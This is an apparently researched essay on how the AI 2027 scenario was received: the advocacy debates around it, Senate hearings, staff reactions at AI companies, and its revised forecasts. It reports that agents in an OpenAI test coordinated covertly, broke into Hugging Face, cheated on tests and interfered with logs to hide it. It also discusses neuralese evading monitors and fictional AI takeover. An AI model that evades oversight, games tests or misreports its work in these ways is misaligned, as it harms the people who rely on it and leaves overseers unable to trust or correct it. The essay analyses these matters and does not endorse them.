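Persuading governments was a secondary aim for the AI Futures Project. A reader of its blog asked who the posts were for, since nobody running a branch of government seemed to read them. Kokotajlo answered that the top priority was to be correct and the next was to explain the ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience. Targeting specific powerful groups was "maybe third priority". He added that the team did talk to people in government and to partisans on both sides, and that its strategy seemed to have worked so far.

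Some of the scenario's supporters thought this was a mistake. After Vance's remark, one of them warned that although the vice president had read the scenario, the administration was still far from changing its priorities because of it. The supporter wanted Kokotajlo to spend less time on research and more time meeting the 100 to 1,000 people who mattered most. Research had prepared him to answer questions that ordinary lobbyists could not, such as why a company can't simply program the goals it wants into an AI. But he would have to learn each person's political constraints and find arguments that fitted them.

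A hardware engineer who did not believe the forecast made a harsher criticism on the project's blog. He said that people who did believe it would instead be forming a campaign group, proposing specific measures and getting their followers to ring Congress, because every month that passed made 2027 harder to change. Kokotajlo replied that his skill was forecasting and that others were doing the advocacy and would probably do it better. He also complained that some people accused him of panicking and others of not panicking enough.

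As Kokotajlo pointed out, the engineer treats the title as a deadline, which makes the engineer's argument weaker than it looks. Someone who expects the disaster to be several years away can reasonably spend a year getting the analysis right. The supporter's argument doesn't depend on the date and is harder to answer. If the aim is for governments to act well, a few hundred well-chosen meetings may matter more than a million readers.

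Another reader doubted that being right would be enough. He recalled Peter Schiff, an investment broker who had predicted the American housing crash. Television networks invited Schiff on constantly, then dropped him once they decided his remedies were a crank's. Kokotajlo answered that respected scientists such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were already saying the risks were real, and that collecting prestige was not what he was best at. His reply explains why other people might persuade governments that the danger exists, but it doesn't show that governments would take his advice about what to do.

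### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 resembled parts of the scenario. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 AI agents to test their cybersecurity skills. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident, described it to senators that September. About 1,200 of the agents joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported Painter's testimony that the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Adler had warned a year earlier about agents that pass each other messages while nobody is watching.

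Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. He called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after it noticed the agents misbehaving, and said it had removed important details from what it published. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*, he asked Altman 16 questions and gave him until 1 October to answer. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, sent his own letter about reports that the agents had also used public websites to coordinate.

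*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) noted that the senator's letter used recent warnings about existential risk, as well as the hacking, to support his inquiry. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* quoted the passage, in which Hawley wrote that three Anthropic researchers had that week put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He had a real attack to investigate and a days-old warning from inside the industry, so he did not need the 2025 scenario to make either point.

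### Kokotajlo before the Senate

The subcommittee's hearing on 30 September was called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Altman declined an invitation to testify. Kokotajlo appeared alongside Painter, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, the law professor Paul Ohm, and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems.

The hacking incident changed what such hearings were about. In June 2025, Clark told the House that an AI had attempted blackmail only in an extreme experiment and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world. By September 2026, senators could ask who should pay for the damage. Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster may have helped to get him a seat, but the hearing was held because of the hacking.

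In his five-minute opening statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who now led the AI Futures Project. He did not mention AI 2027, though he described much of its plot. He said AI companies were trying to automate AI research and guessed that they had about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028, before the Congress elected in November 2026 finishes its term. He meant the whole research process, a later milestone than the superhuman coder he had discussed on Hard Fork.

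He told the senators that the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face numbered about a thousand, and that automated research would produce groups hundreds of times larger. The scenario has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, about 300 times as many. He said engineers today are like managers with AI employees, but would become like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs and would depend on those AIs to explain what was going on.

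He also argued that it was getting harder to notice when an AI has the wrong goals, because AIs increasingly know when people are testing them, are becoming good enough at hacking to cover their tracks, and write out reasoning from which people can learn less than before. He added that he had predicted the last of these changes. AI 2027 does so in its passages on neuralese, and this was the closest he came to citing his own work. His evidence was the July attack and a written remark by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, that he barely looked at raw code any more.

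Kokotajlo recommended much more transparency. METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents, and had six days on OpenAI's premises. He compared this to inviting someone to Jurassic Park to investigate one death while refusing to answer questions about the other dinosaurs that had escaped. He also recommended moving computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for AI research and development, and suggested a figure such as 10% instead.

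Such a cut would be large, but its effect would fade. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and doubles its total every year. Research falls at once from 50 units to 10, and then grows with the total. It gets back to 50 units after

log₂(50 ÷ 10) ≈ 2.3 years

On these invented figures, the limit delays the event by a little over two years, which is a long time if the event has even odds of arriving within 27 months. For a longer delay, the government would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total as well. Kokotajlo proposed checking whether any such policy was working by seeing whether progress towards automated research slowed at the two companies.

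### What the senators made of it

Hawley wanted AI makers to be liable for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers are, which he summed up as "if you break it, you pay for it". Ohm told the senators that existing law might cover some cases, but that criminal statutes usually depend on proving what a person intended, which is awkward when an AI did the damage. A viewer who commented on Kokotajlo's published statement agreed with him that liability was necessary but not enough. The companies have much to gain from being first to AGI, and any penalty would come long after the harm.

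Transparency had wide support. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that many incidents never became public. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, wrote that several lawmakers backed more public reporting, but credited the proposal to Painter. Since two witnesses were asking for much the same thing, Kokotajlo's testimony probably made little difference here. His predicted date probably made little difference either, because Hobbhahn gave the senators a similar warning that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years.

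Of his proposals, the limit on research computing was the one the others were least likely to have made, and it met the objection Vance had raised in Rome. Liu reported that Kokotajlo's description of AIs building AIs led to a debate about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, said that China would not pause if America did. Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place".

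Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, questioned the premise. He asked why China's government, which controls the internet and social media so tightly, would let AI agents run wild in its own economy. In the slowdown ending, China's leaders similarly have their own reasons to fear an AI they can't control, but Gallego presented his point as common sense about Beijing and cited nobody. He then asked Hobbhahn how soon AIs would communicate in ways people could not follow. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, because researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English the year before.

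The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced earlier that month went much further than Kokotajlo's recommendations. It would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and they cited the attack on Hugging Face in support.

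## Responses from staff at AI companies

A few days after AI 2027 launched, Scott Alexander posted *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that if AI improves as fast as the scenario predicts, nobody will have time to pass a safety law or build a mass movement, so the outcome will depend on people inside AI companies. It will depend on how much the leadership prioritizes safety, whether the alignment team is skilled enough, and whether ordinary employees grumble or revolt. Campaigners were then asking safety-minded people to quit the companies. Alexander was tempted to tell them to join, though he warned that he had not checked the idea with people who had thought about it more.

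Two Anthropic employees, Jack Clark and Saffron Huang, commented on the scenario under their own names, and neither objected mainly to its dates. Much of what is publicly known about other employees' opinions comes from Kokotajlo, who has many friends at the companies and would like them to agree with him.

### What the companies already expected

Staff at AI companies were already familiar with the idea that AGI was close before AI 2027 was published. AI 2027 opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. It also quotes Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

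In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, quoted the submission and said it knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI. It also said that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. An Anthropic employee who believed this forecast had no reason to find the scenario too fast, though the scenario could still have changed what she expected to go wrong.

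The AI 2027 team was also close to the industry. Jonas Vollmer, the project's chief operating officer, worked at a venture capital firm that was an early investor in Anthropic, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun that his forecasts were in some sense just the wisdom of experts who had been following the field. He thought dozens of people could have written his 2021 post, but they were busy building AI at Anthropic or OpenAI, or trying to make it safe.

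### Scenarios inside OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees had already seen shorter, rougher scenarios that Kokotajlo wrote for internal circulation when he worked there. He has said that the company did not want him to publish them. One of these scenarios gave him the idea that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly start asking for safety rules, because they would gain from slowing the leader down.

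The slowdown ending also resembles what OpenAI staff used to say their company would do. Kokotajlo recalls that when he joined in 2022, most of the colleagues he talked to assumed that OpenAI would pause once its AI was close to automating research. They said it needed to be ahead so that it would be able to stop. By the time he left in 2024, he no longer believed it would pause.

The AI 2027 team gave a talk at OpenAI within weeks of publication. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention it briefly, along with talks at Harvard and the Federation of American Scientists, but do not report who spoke, who came or how the audience reacted. Someone at OpenAI was evidently willing to host them, even though Kokotajlo had left after a public quarrel a year earlier. The talk may also have reached people new to the subject. By Kokotajlo's account, OpenAI doubled in size several times while he was there, and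 many of the newcomers came for the salaries and had never thought much about superintelligence.

### Jack Clark on the missing governments

Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, discussed AI 2027 that spring in his newsletter, Import AI. He was struck by how little the scenario's governments had to do with inventing the technology. They built infrastructure for the companies, added security and eventually negotiated treaties with one another. He thought this made sense but found it deeply worrying, and he called the "bit-player status of governments" in such an important event "ahistorical and bizarre".

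AI 2027 gives governments a somewhat larger part than Clark's complaint suggests. The American government comes to work with the companies much as it does with defence contractors, and officials sit on the committee that decides what to do about Agent-4. Alexander expected governments to step in once AI became good at hacking, and to treat AI companies much as they treat uranium miners. But in the story the government gets involved after the companies have made most of the technical choices, so the complaint still has some force.

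Kokotajlo has since said that the American government got involved sooner and more aggressively than his team expected. His examples were export controls on Anthropic's model Mythos and a threat against the company to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. This supports Clark's criticism that the scenario's governments were oddly passive.

Clark did not mention the scenario when he testified to the House that June, although he had already written about it. Witnesses may know a text without citing it, so an official transcript that doesn't name AI 2027 is weak evidence that they were unaware of it.

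### Saffron Huang's objections

Huang studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic and previously worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute. She criticised AI 2027 on X, then discussed it with her friend Jessica Dai in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation for Reboot, a publication about technology and power. Huang gave her own opinions and did not claim to speak for Anthropic.

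Her best-known objection was that a vivid forecast could help bring about what it describes, a point Kevin Roose had already raised with Kokotajlo on Hard Fork. She thought the authors' credentials would make that future look inevitable to people who had not thought much about AI. She also thought the authors had buried in a footnote their hope that none of it would happen.

Kokotajlo answered her on X. According to Huang, he said that the team did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted that it had that much influence. He said recommendations would come later and would make more sense to people who understood where AI was heading by default. As on Hard Fork, he said he preferred a public conversation to using influence in private. His reason this time was that there were "no adults in the room".

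Huang suspected that he underrated his influence, and asked why the team had not waited to publish the forecast and the recommendations together. The recommendations appeared 15 months later, as AI 2040. If the team had waited, it would have lost more than a year of public discussion when it thought superintelligence might be two or three years away. But publishing the forecast first left readers with a frightening forecast and very little advice for 15 months.

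Kokotajlo's answer is in some tension with Alexander's point about insiders. If a few people inside a company will decide everything, a million outside readers can matter only by changing what those people do. Alexander suggested getting or forcing the companies to publish safety cases, which are detailed arguments that a system is safe. He thought this would raise the number of people checking the companies' plans from tens to hundreds. Public pressure could help bring this about, but only if the public asked for it, and the scenario's main text contains no such request.

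Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, also said that she didn't "really get anything from this in terms of what I can do". A friend who works in AI safety told her that the scenario was depressing. Huang's remark is the clearest first-hand evidence of its effect on someone at an AI company, and the scenario had almost no effect on her. She would have preferred a version that showed where people could have changed the outcome. She noted that players in the tabletop exercises get this because they act and then see what follows, but that readers of the story don't.

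### Is the forecast checkable?

Huang and Dai both found the scenario hard to evaluate because it presents its claims as one smooth narrative, and readers have to check for themselves which claims rest on research. Huang had seen a chart in the supplements with a line and a warning that the uncertainty was very large, but readers remember the line and forget the warning. She asked why the chart showed that line and not a completely different one if the true error bars would fill the whole plot.

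Alexander's partial answer was that many people had missed the supplements, which he said turned a "cool story" into a serious contribution to the debate. This does not address Huang's complaint, because she had found the supplements and still couldn't connect them to particular events in the story.

Kokotajlo defended the format by arguing that dates make a forecaster accountable. He told Sun that two people who each write a dated scenario can compare them, find the month in which they diverge, and later see who was right. He expected 2027 to be "a mess", with critics going through everything his team had got wrong. Dai doubted that dates would have this effect. She predicted that if something forecast for November 2025 failed to happen, the team would say that the general trend still held. The team's two bets leave less room for this kind of excuse than the story does, because they have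 judges and deadlines.

Huang and Kokotajlo also disagreed about what it means when experts agree. Huang noted that the forces driving the story were "the exact things that AI safety researchers specifically are already worried about", which made her suspect that the authors had found what they were looking for. Kokotajlo thought the point of the exercise was to pass on what well-informed people believed. Both could be right, and the overlap makes it harder to tell whether AI 2027 influenced safety researchers at the companies, since those who agree with it may already have held the same opinions.

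### Votes, treaties and lie detectors

Huang's other major criticism was about politics. In AI 2027, humanity's future depends on whether a committee votes 6–4 one way or the other, so two people changing their minds would decide it. She called this a "very 'neat' understanding of power" and a bleak one. She thought AI 2027 underrated institutions and international coordination, which are central to discussions of climate change. She also asked why AI safety researchers who are terrified of misaligned AI would hand their own work to huge numbers of AI copies without sufficient checks.

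In the scenario, the answer to the last question is that DeepCent is close behind and the AIs are better at the research than the humans. Whether frightened people would behave like that under pressure is a matter of judgement, and Huang works at one of the companies where it might happen.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors had thought about coordination more than she gave them credit for. He told Sun about a tabletop exercise in which the players had their AIs build a reliable lie detector for humans. The American and Chinese leaderships could then be asked each day whether anyone on their side was cheating on a treaty, which made it possible to trust a treaty. The American president also began to test his own people for loyalty. Several failed, and a coup and a counter-coup followed.

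Kokotajlo's favourite example of a surprise from the exercises was about international cooperation, but a device made that cooperation possible, and inspectors, trade and diplomacy had little to do with it. Huang had complained about this tendency to treat "technical stuff" as what matters. Alexander had also noticed that officials could lie to their president about the real plan and then send him to be tested by the device, and he would pass.

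### The models as readers

Sun raised another version of the self-fulfilling prophecy with Kokotajlo. AI companies train their models on internet text, which may include AI 2027, and a model trained on many stories about AI takeovers might learn to behave like the AIs in them. The scenario could then influence AI companies' products even if none of their employees read it.

Kokotajlo was not very worried that training on AI 2027 would lead an AI to seize power. He compared a company in this position to engineers who find raccoons living in the machinery of their moon rocket. They should take the raccoons out, but nobody should then get on the rocket. Similarly, developers should remove AI 2027 from the training data, but an AI that would seize power because of a story is unsafe with or without it. That is a good reason to distrust such an AI, but it does not show that the story would do no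 harm in the hands of a careless company. Kokotajlo was much more worried that companies would quote the scenario to investors, and said this sometimes kept him up at night.

### What staff say in private

Kokotajlo told Sun that it was a "crazy open secret" that many people at AI companies expected something more or less like AI 2027. He said they hadn't written about it because they were too busy making it happen, and because people who never write down a forecast can't be criticised when it turns out wrong. His own time at OpenAI suggests a third reason, that an employer may not allow it.

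Kokotajlo especially wanted to hear from company staff who thought that everything would be fine, and asked them for at least a tenth of the detail in AI 2027. On the day of the interview, Altman happened to publish a post about what he expected in 2025, 2026 and 2027. Kokotajlo was disappointed that it didn't explain how AI would be made safe or who would control it. Altman's post went year by year, like the scenario, but he had enough other reasons to write about the next three years.

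In the summer of 2026, shortly before AI 2040 came out, Kokotajlo said that private reactions to AI 2027 had changed. When it appeared, many of his friends in the industry and in nonprofits told him that such things would happen but would probably take a couple of years longer. By the time he spoke, opinion was split about evenly. People at Anthropic and OpenAI often told him that 2027 was basically right, "just like you wrote". He had since moved his forecasts later, and they urged him to bring them back to 2027 or 2028. He found this disquieting.

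He was describing private conversations, and he gave no names or numbers. The people who discuss forecasts with him are probably more interested in short timelines than their colleagues are, and friends may be polite. But he had no obvious reason to invent advice that contradicted his own published dates.

If the account is accurate, the scenario was familiar enough inside two leading companies to serve as a reference point, but that does not mean it changed anyone's forecast there. These employees had spent the intervening year watching their own models improve, which is a much better reason to expect automated research soon than a story from 2025. The influence may even have run the other way, with the staff trying to change the forecaster's mind.

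### Calls to pace the frontier

By the summer and autumn of 2026, some people in the AI industry publicly supported slowing down. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Their titles recall the choice between the two endings of AI 2027, but both texts could have had other causes. OpenAI employees were talking about a pause in 2022, Anthropic had forecast powerful AI by early 2027 before the scenario came out, and by September OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Linking either text to AI 2027 would require a mention of the scenario by name or a detail that appears nowhere else.

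The September call also fits badly with Kokotajlo's internal scenario at OpenAI, which predicted that trailing companies would ask for safety rules. The call came from Anthropic, which by his own reckoning in 2026 had moved from second place to first.

### The decision about neuralese

Alexander described a specific, testable way the scenario might change a decision inside a company. In the race ending, OpenBrain's AIs reason and communicate with one another in neuralese instead of English. They become faster and more capable, but the researchers can no longer check whether an AI is scheming or what the AIs are discussing.

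In the slowdown ending, the company accepts weaker performance to keep its AIs reasoning in English. Older AIs that are too simple to plot read all of this reasoning, along with the messages between AIs. This prevents the newer systems from coordinating against their makers, and they help invent better safety techniques while people are still in control.

Alexander hoped that researchers facing this choice in real life would think, "Hey, isn't this the decision that doomed humanity in that AI 2027 thing?" A less demanding possibility was that the technology needed for neuralese would also produce simple AIs that could translate it, so companies could keep monitoring.

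For Alexander's hope to come true, the researchers would have to remember the story, and their company would have to be able to afford the safer choice. Suppose that a company is two months ahead of its rival, as OpenBrain is, and that keeping to English makes its progress 20% slower. Its lead disappears after

2 months ÷ 0.2 = 10 months

In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives about six months after the vote, so the company would still be ahead at that point. If using English halved its speed, the lead would last only four months, and remembering the story would be less likely to settle the argument. The 20% and 50% figures are invented, but most executives would care more about the real figure than about anything they had read.

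The choice may also never come before a committee. The partly non-English reasoning that Hobbhahn described to the Senate looks more like gradual drift during training than a decision to adopt neuralese. If readable reasoning disappears little by little, a story that teaches people to recognise a single fateful choice may not help them much.

Developers were discussing the subject. In May 2025, Patel interviewed two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, in an episode with a segment titled "Neuralese". He had interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander the month before, so the scenario may have prompted him to raise the topic, but researchers who train reasoning models have to think about the form of that reasoning anyway. Alexander's hope would be supported if a developer kept a model's reasoning readable and named AI 2027 as one of the reasons.

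## The change of forecast dates and the reaction to it

Kokotajlo had been changing his forecast for years before newspapers covered the changes. In 2018 he gave AI a 30% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, which Lifland reads as a median of roughly 2070. By December 2022 his median for AGI was 2027, and it stayed there for two years. He then began to move it later, and in the winter of 2025–26 critics and journalists reported this as a delay to the predicted apocalypse. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates most of the way back, which received much less publicity.

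### The medians

Lifland set out the history in January 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The project counts an AI as AGI if it is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every intellectual task, which is a stricter test than many forecasters use. These are the two men's medians for it:

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
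|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when the team began its first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when AI 2027 came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

While the two forecasters worked on the scenario, the gap between their forecasts shrank from eleven years to three, mostly because Lifland moved his seven years earlier. He had good reasons for some of this, such as AI systems doing better than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. But he thinks his move from 2038 to 2035 came at least partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

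Kokotajlo moved his forecast later in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had estimated when AI would reach the top of the scale on tests like RE-Bench, then added time for the skills those tests leave out. Kokotajlo found this convincing, though he suspected that disappointing gains from larger training runs had already influenced his intuitions. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median forecast two years later, after the team corrected its forecasting model and evidence emerged that AI tools could slow programmers down.

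In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". When people asked him for a date, he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November the team added its note about the year to the scenario's front page. It described the medians as "somewhat longer" than 2027 but did not give them. Lifland's was four years later. At the end of December, the team published a new forecasting model to replace the two that had accompanied AI 2027.

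### "Officially" postponed

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus told readers that they could rest more easily, but that the world had been planning around a fantasy. He wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. This is barely true, since a forecaster whose median is around 2030 thinks the chance of AGI by then is about even. Marcus, by contrast, stated flatly that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, a firmer prediction than any the AI 2027 team made about 2027.

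The team had not withdrawn its main claim either. In January the AI Futures Project said it still believed, as it had in April 2025, that superintelligence might come soon, that governments and others should prepare for that, and that nobody could confidently name the year.

Marcus also reported that Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI (not the journalist with the same surname who covered the Senate hearing), had noticed the change and was angry at having been, in Marcus's words, "sold a bill of goods". If Marcus described the complaint fairly, it is evidence that the scenario had reached someone in the White House besides Vance, and one who worked on AI policy every day. It is weaker evidence that Krishnan had acted on the scenario, since he could have been annoyed because he had believed the forecast or because he had spent months arguing with people who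 did.

Marcus went further and claimed that the United States had built its "entire national policy (such as it is)" around an unsound idea about AI.

### Which policy?

Marcus did not name a policy, so testing his charge means looking at what the administration was doing. Its best-known position was opposition to regulation, which Vance had set out in Paris before AI 2027 appeared. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls his warning against "hand-wringing about safety" and describes a common view among Trump officials at the time that AI's abilities were greatly exaggerated. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, complained of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to win favourable regulation. Officials who thought this had no reason to base a policy on AI 2027, since their opposition to regulation makes more sense if the scenario is wrong.

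Krishnan and AI 2027 both describe a race with China, but the races have different goals. According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Krishnan said in September 2025 that he wanted most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. That race would be worth winning even if nobody ever built AGI. In AI 2027, the two countries race to build a superintelligence first, and market share matters very little.

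The American Conservative reported, when Krishnan announced that he was leaving the White House, that he had also been instrumental in writing the December 2025 executive order limiting state regulation of AI. By then Kokotajlo had publicly moved his AGI forecast to "around 2030", so the order can hardly have depended on a belief that he still expected AGI in 2027. It also went against the wishes of many people alarmed by the scenario, who wanted more oversight of AI companies.

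Some officials may still have planned around a very early date for AGI, but they had a more authoritative source for one in the forecast that Anthropic sent the White House in March 2025. Companies spending heavily on data centres also had their own forecasts, which weakens Marcus's further claim that the economy was being rebuilt around the same myth.

Marcus suggested that the scenario might have reached the government through podcasts. He thought the White House took its cues from shows such as All-In, Hard Fork and Dwarkesh Patel's, which he said had promoted AI 2027 while refusing to let him reply. They may well have turned him down, but Hard Fork read out David Autor's objection on air, and Patel asked about obstacles to fast progress so often that *Introducing AI 2027* proposed a drinking game based on his questions. Marcus also cited the resemblance between some of the scenario's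 talking points and Washington's, but AI companies had been telling Washington similar things for months.

The charge also assumes that the authors gave 2027 as their median and then withdrew it. Kokotajlo had publicly abandoned that median in February 2025, before the scenario came out, and the subtitle of Alexander's launch post was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Officials who had followed Kokotajlo since 2022 could correctly remember him saying 2027, but those who first encountered the forecast in April 2025 would have seen the later date if they read the footnotes or the launch post.

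Marcus knew about the authors' doubts, because his first review had pointed out that the research supplement expressed less confidence in 2027 than the main text did. He could fairly have written in November that the authors were now even less sure of a date that most of them had never thought probable.

### January's headlines

On 6 January 2026 The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline for AI doom. The article, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. It noted that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. It also asked outside experts what the delay meant. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, said that "AGI" had been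 a useful term when AI could only play games like chess and Go, but that today's systems were already quite general.

Other outlets repeated the story within days, and several got the original scenario wrong:

| Outlet | What it published | What the authors had written |
|---|---|---|
| Inc | A headline that the expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 | In the race ending, humanity dies in mid-2030 |
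| Daily Mirror | A headline promising "exactly how long is left" | The new forecast gave no date for human extinction |
| TechCentral.ie | Humanity might die out "by the mid-2030s" | Mid-2030, which is up to five years earlier |
| eWeek | 2027 had been a "central estimate" | It was the most likely year, and the medians were later |

TechCentral.ie probably misread "mid-2030". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* tried to correct the idea that the authors had been certain, but introduced a smaller mistake. The headline of The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* attributed that warning to an expert in a "doom timeline". The words came from Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who told the paper that he did not agree with the timeline. The Independent also presented Kokotajlo's remarks on X as his explanation of the December model,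 but he had made them in November, before the model came out.

### Where 2034 came from

The year 2034 was an output of the new model, not Kokotajlo's forecast. The model's website let visitors choose the input values, and at first it displayed a result based on Lifland's median for each one. Journalists compared that result with the scenario's 2027, which was Kokotajlo's most likely year.

It was not quite Lifland's forecast either, because putting the median of every input into a model does not generally give the median of the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has to pass through two stages, and that each has a 60% chance of taking 2 years and a 40% chance of taking 6. The median for each stage is 2 years, so a model that uses the medians gives a total of 4. But the chance that both stages are quick is only

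0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

The total has a 64% chance of being at least 8 years, and its true median is 8. Finding the median requires running the model many times with different inputs and taking the middle result. The team did this for its main estimates, then adjusted them by judgement for what the model left out.

The difference was large. In January 2026, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was January 2035. Superintelligence comes after AGI, so his median for it could not have been 2034. Few readers of these headlines would have guessed that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030.

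A fair comparison is between each forecaster's median and his own earlier one. If a bare year such as 2028 means the middle of that year, as Lifland assumes, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI became about two and a half years later over nine months, and Lifland's three and a half years later. Both changes were big, and a newspaper could have criticized them without comparing different kinds of number. The Independent reported a three-year delay, which was close to both. A reader who saw only 2027 and 2034 would have thought the delay was about twice as long.

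The AI Futures Project called the comparison wrong but admitted it was an easy mistake, since the team had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. The website did state that the displayed dates used Lifland's parameters. After the articles appeared, the team changed the default parameters to Kokotajlo's.

### Was the title to blame?

The authors say they were never confident about 2027 and had written this in several places. Before November 2025, the front page mentioned the later median forecasts only in a footnote. Critics reply that a team that puts a single year in its title should expect people to remember the year and forget the footnote.

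In August 2026 Lifland said on *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that basically everyone on the team had seen 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it. He also said that a vague scenario is more likely to be true, but that a detailed one gives people specific claims to examine and is useful even if each claim is unlikely.

This explains why the scenario needed dates, but not why it used those particular ones. One reader of an online discussion suggested that 2029 or 2030 would have been a better choice, given the medians. He argued that the public would have found either year shockingly soon, so the warning would have lost nothing. If 2027 passed without a disaster, he said, people would say that the "tech-bro idiots" were always wrong and might ignore the rest. Another participant answered that prudence could also favor the earlier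 date, because it is worth warning people about a serious danger that might arrive much sooner than they expect, even if the early date is less than 50% likely.

Lifland's rule was that a scenario may use the most likely year if it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about what it is. AI 2027 narrowly meets the first condition, since Alexander described it as an 80th percentile fast scenario. It does less well on the second, because few people who came across the title will have read a footnote. Lifland has said it would probably have been reasonable for him to push for dates between his own and Kokotajlo's, though the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view. He also said the team had not explicitly considered which year would spread best.

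Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, which may also have made it too fast. In the two-stage example, a writer who always picks the likelier event would make both stages quick and finish the story after 4 years. That total has a 36% chance, while the most likely total, 8 years, has a 48% chance. A scenario can therefore be sensible at every step and still finish earlier than its author thinks most likely. This cannot be the main reason for the dates in AI 2027, which matched a median that Kokotajlo already held, but it is a reason to expect other scenarios written this way to run early.

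Like the title, the main forecast chart that the team circulated suggested an early date. It put Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in 2028, although his overall median, after allowing for flaws in the model, was 2030. He explained that the team had not had time to draw a second chart showing its overall views. When a reader predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, Lifland agreed that the team could perhaps have signalled its doubts more strongly, but he worried that more caveats would have made the team less credible to readers who were not used to them.

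He may have been right about the credibility, but the title later caused the team problems. The critics are right that it made a misreading likely, and Inc's headline made this sort of mistake by attaching the year in the title to the ending of the story. The title is less of an excuse for The Guardian, which knew that 2027 was only the most likely year and still compared it with 2034.

### The move back

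The project published *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* in April 2026. Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave it the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The update moved both men's medians for the automated coder, the point at which AI can do all of an AI company's coding, about a year and a half earlier:

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | end of 2027 | 2030 |
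| January 2026 (automated coder) | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 (automated coder) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The superhuman coder in the first row is a slightly different milestone, so small differences between that row and the others mean little. Still, a year after publication Lifland's forecast had returned to its original date, and Kokotajlo's was about six months later than his original one. Most of the postponement that Marcus announced had been reversed in less than half a year.

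An August 2026 post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, compared events with the scenario and estimated that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If the real pace stayed within that range, the same milestone would take between

23 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 26 months and 23 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 33 months

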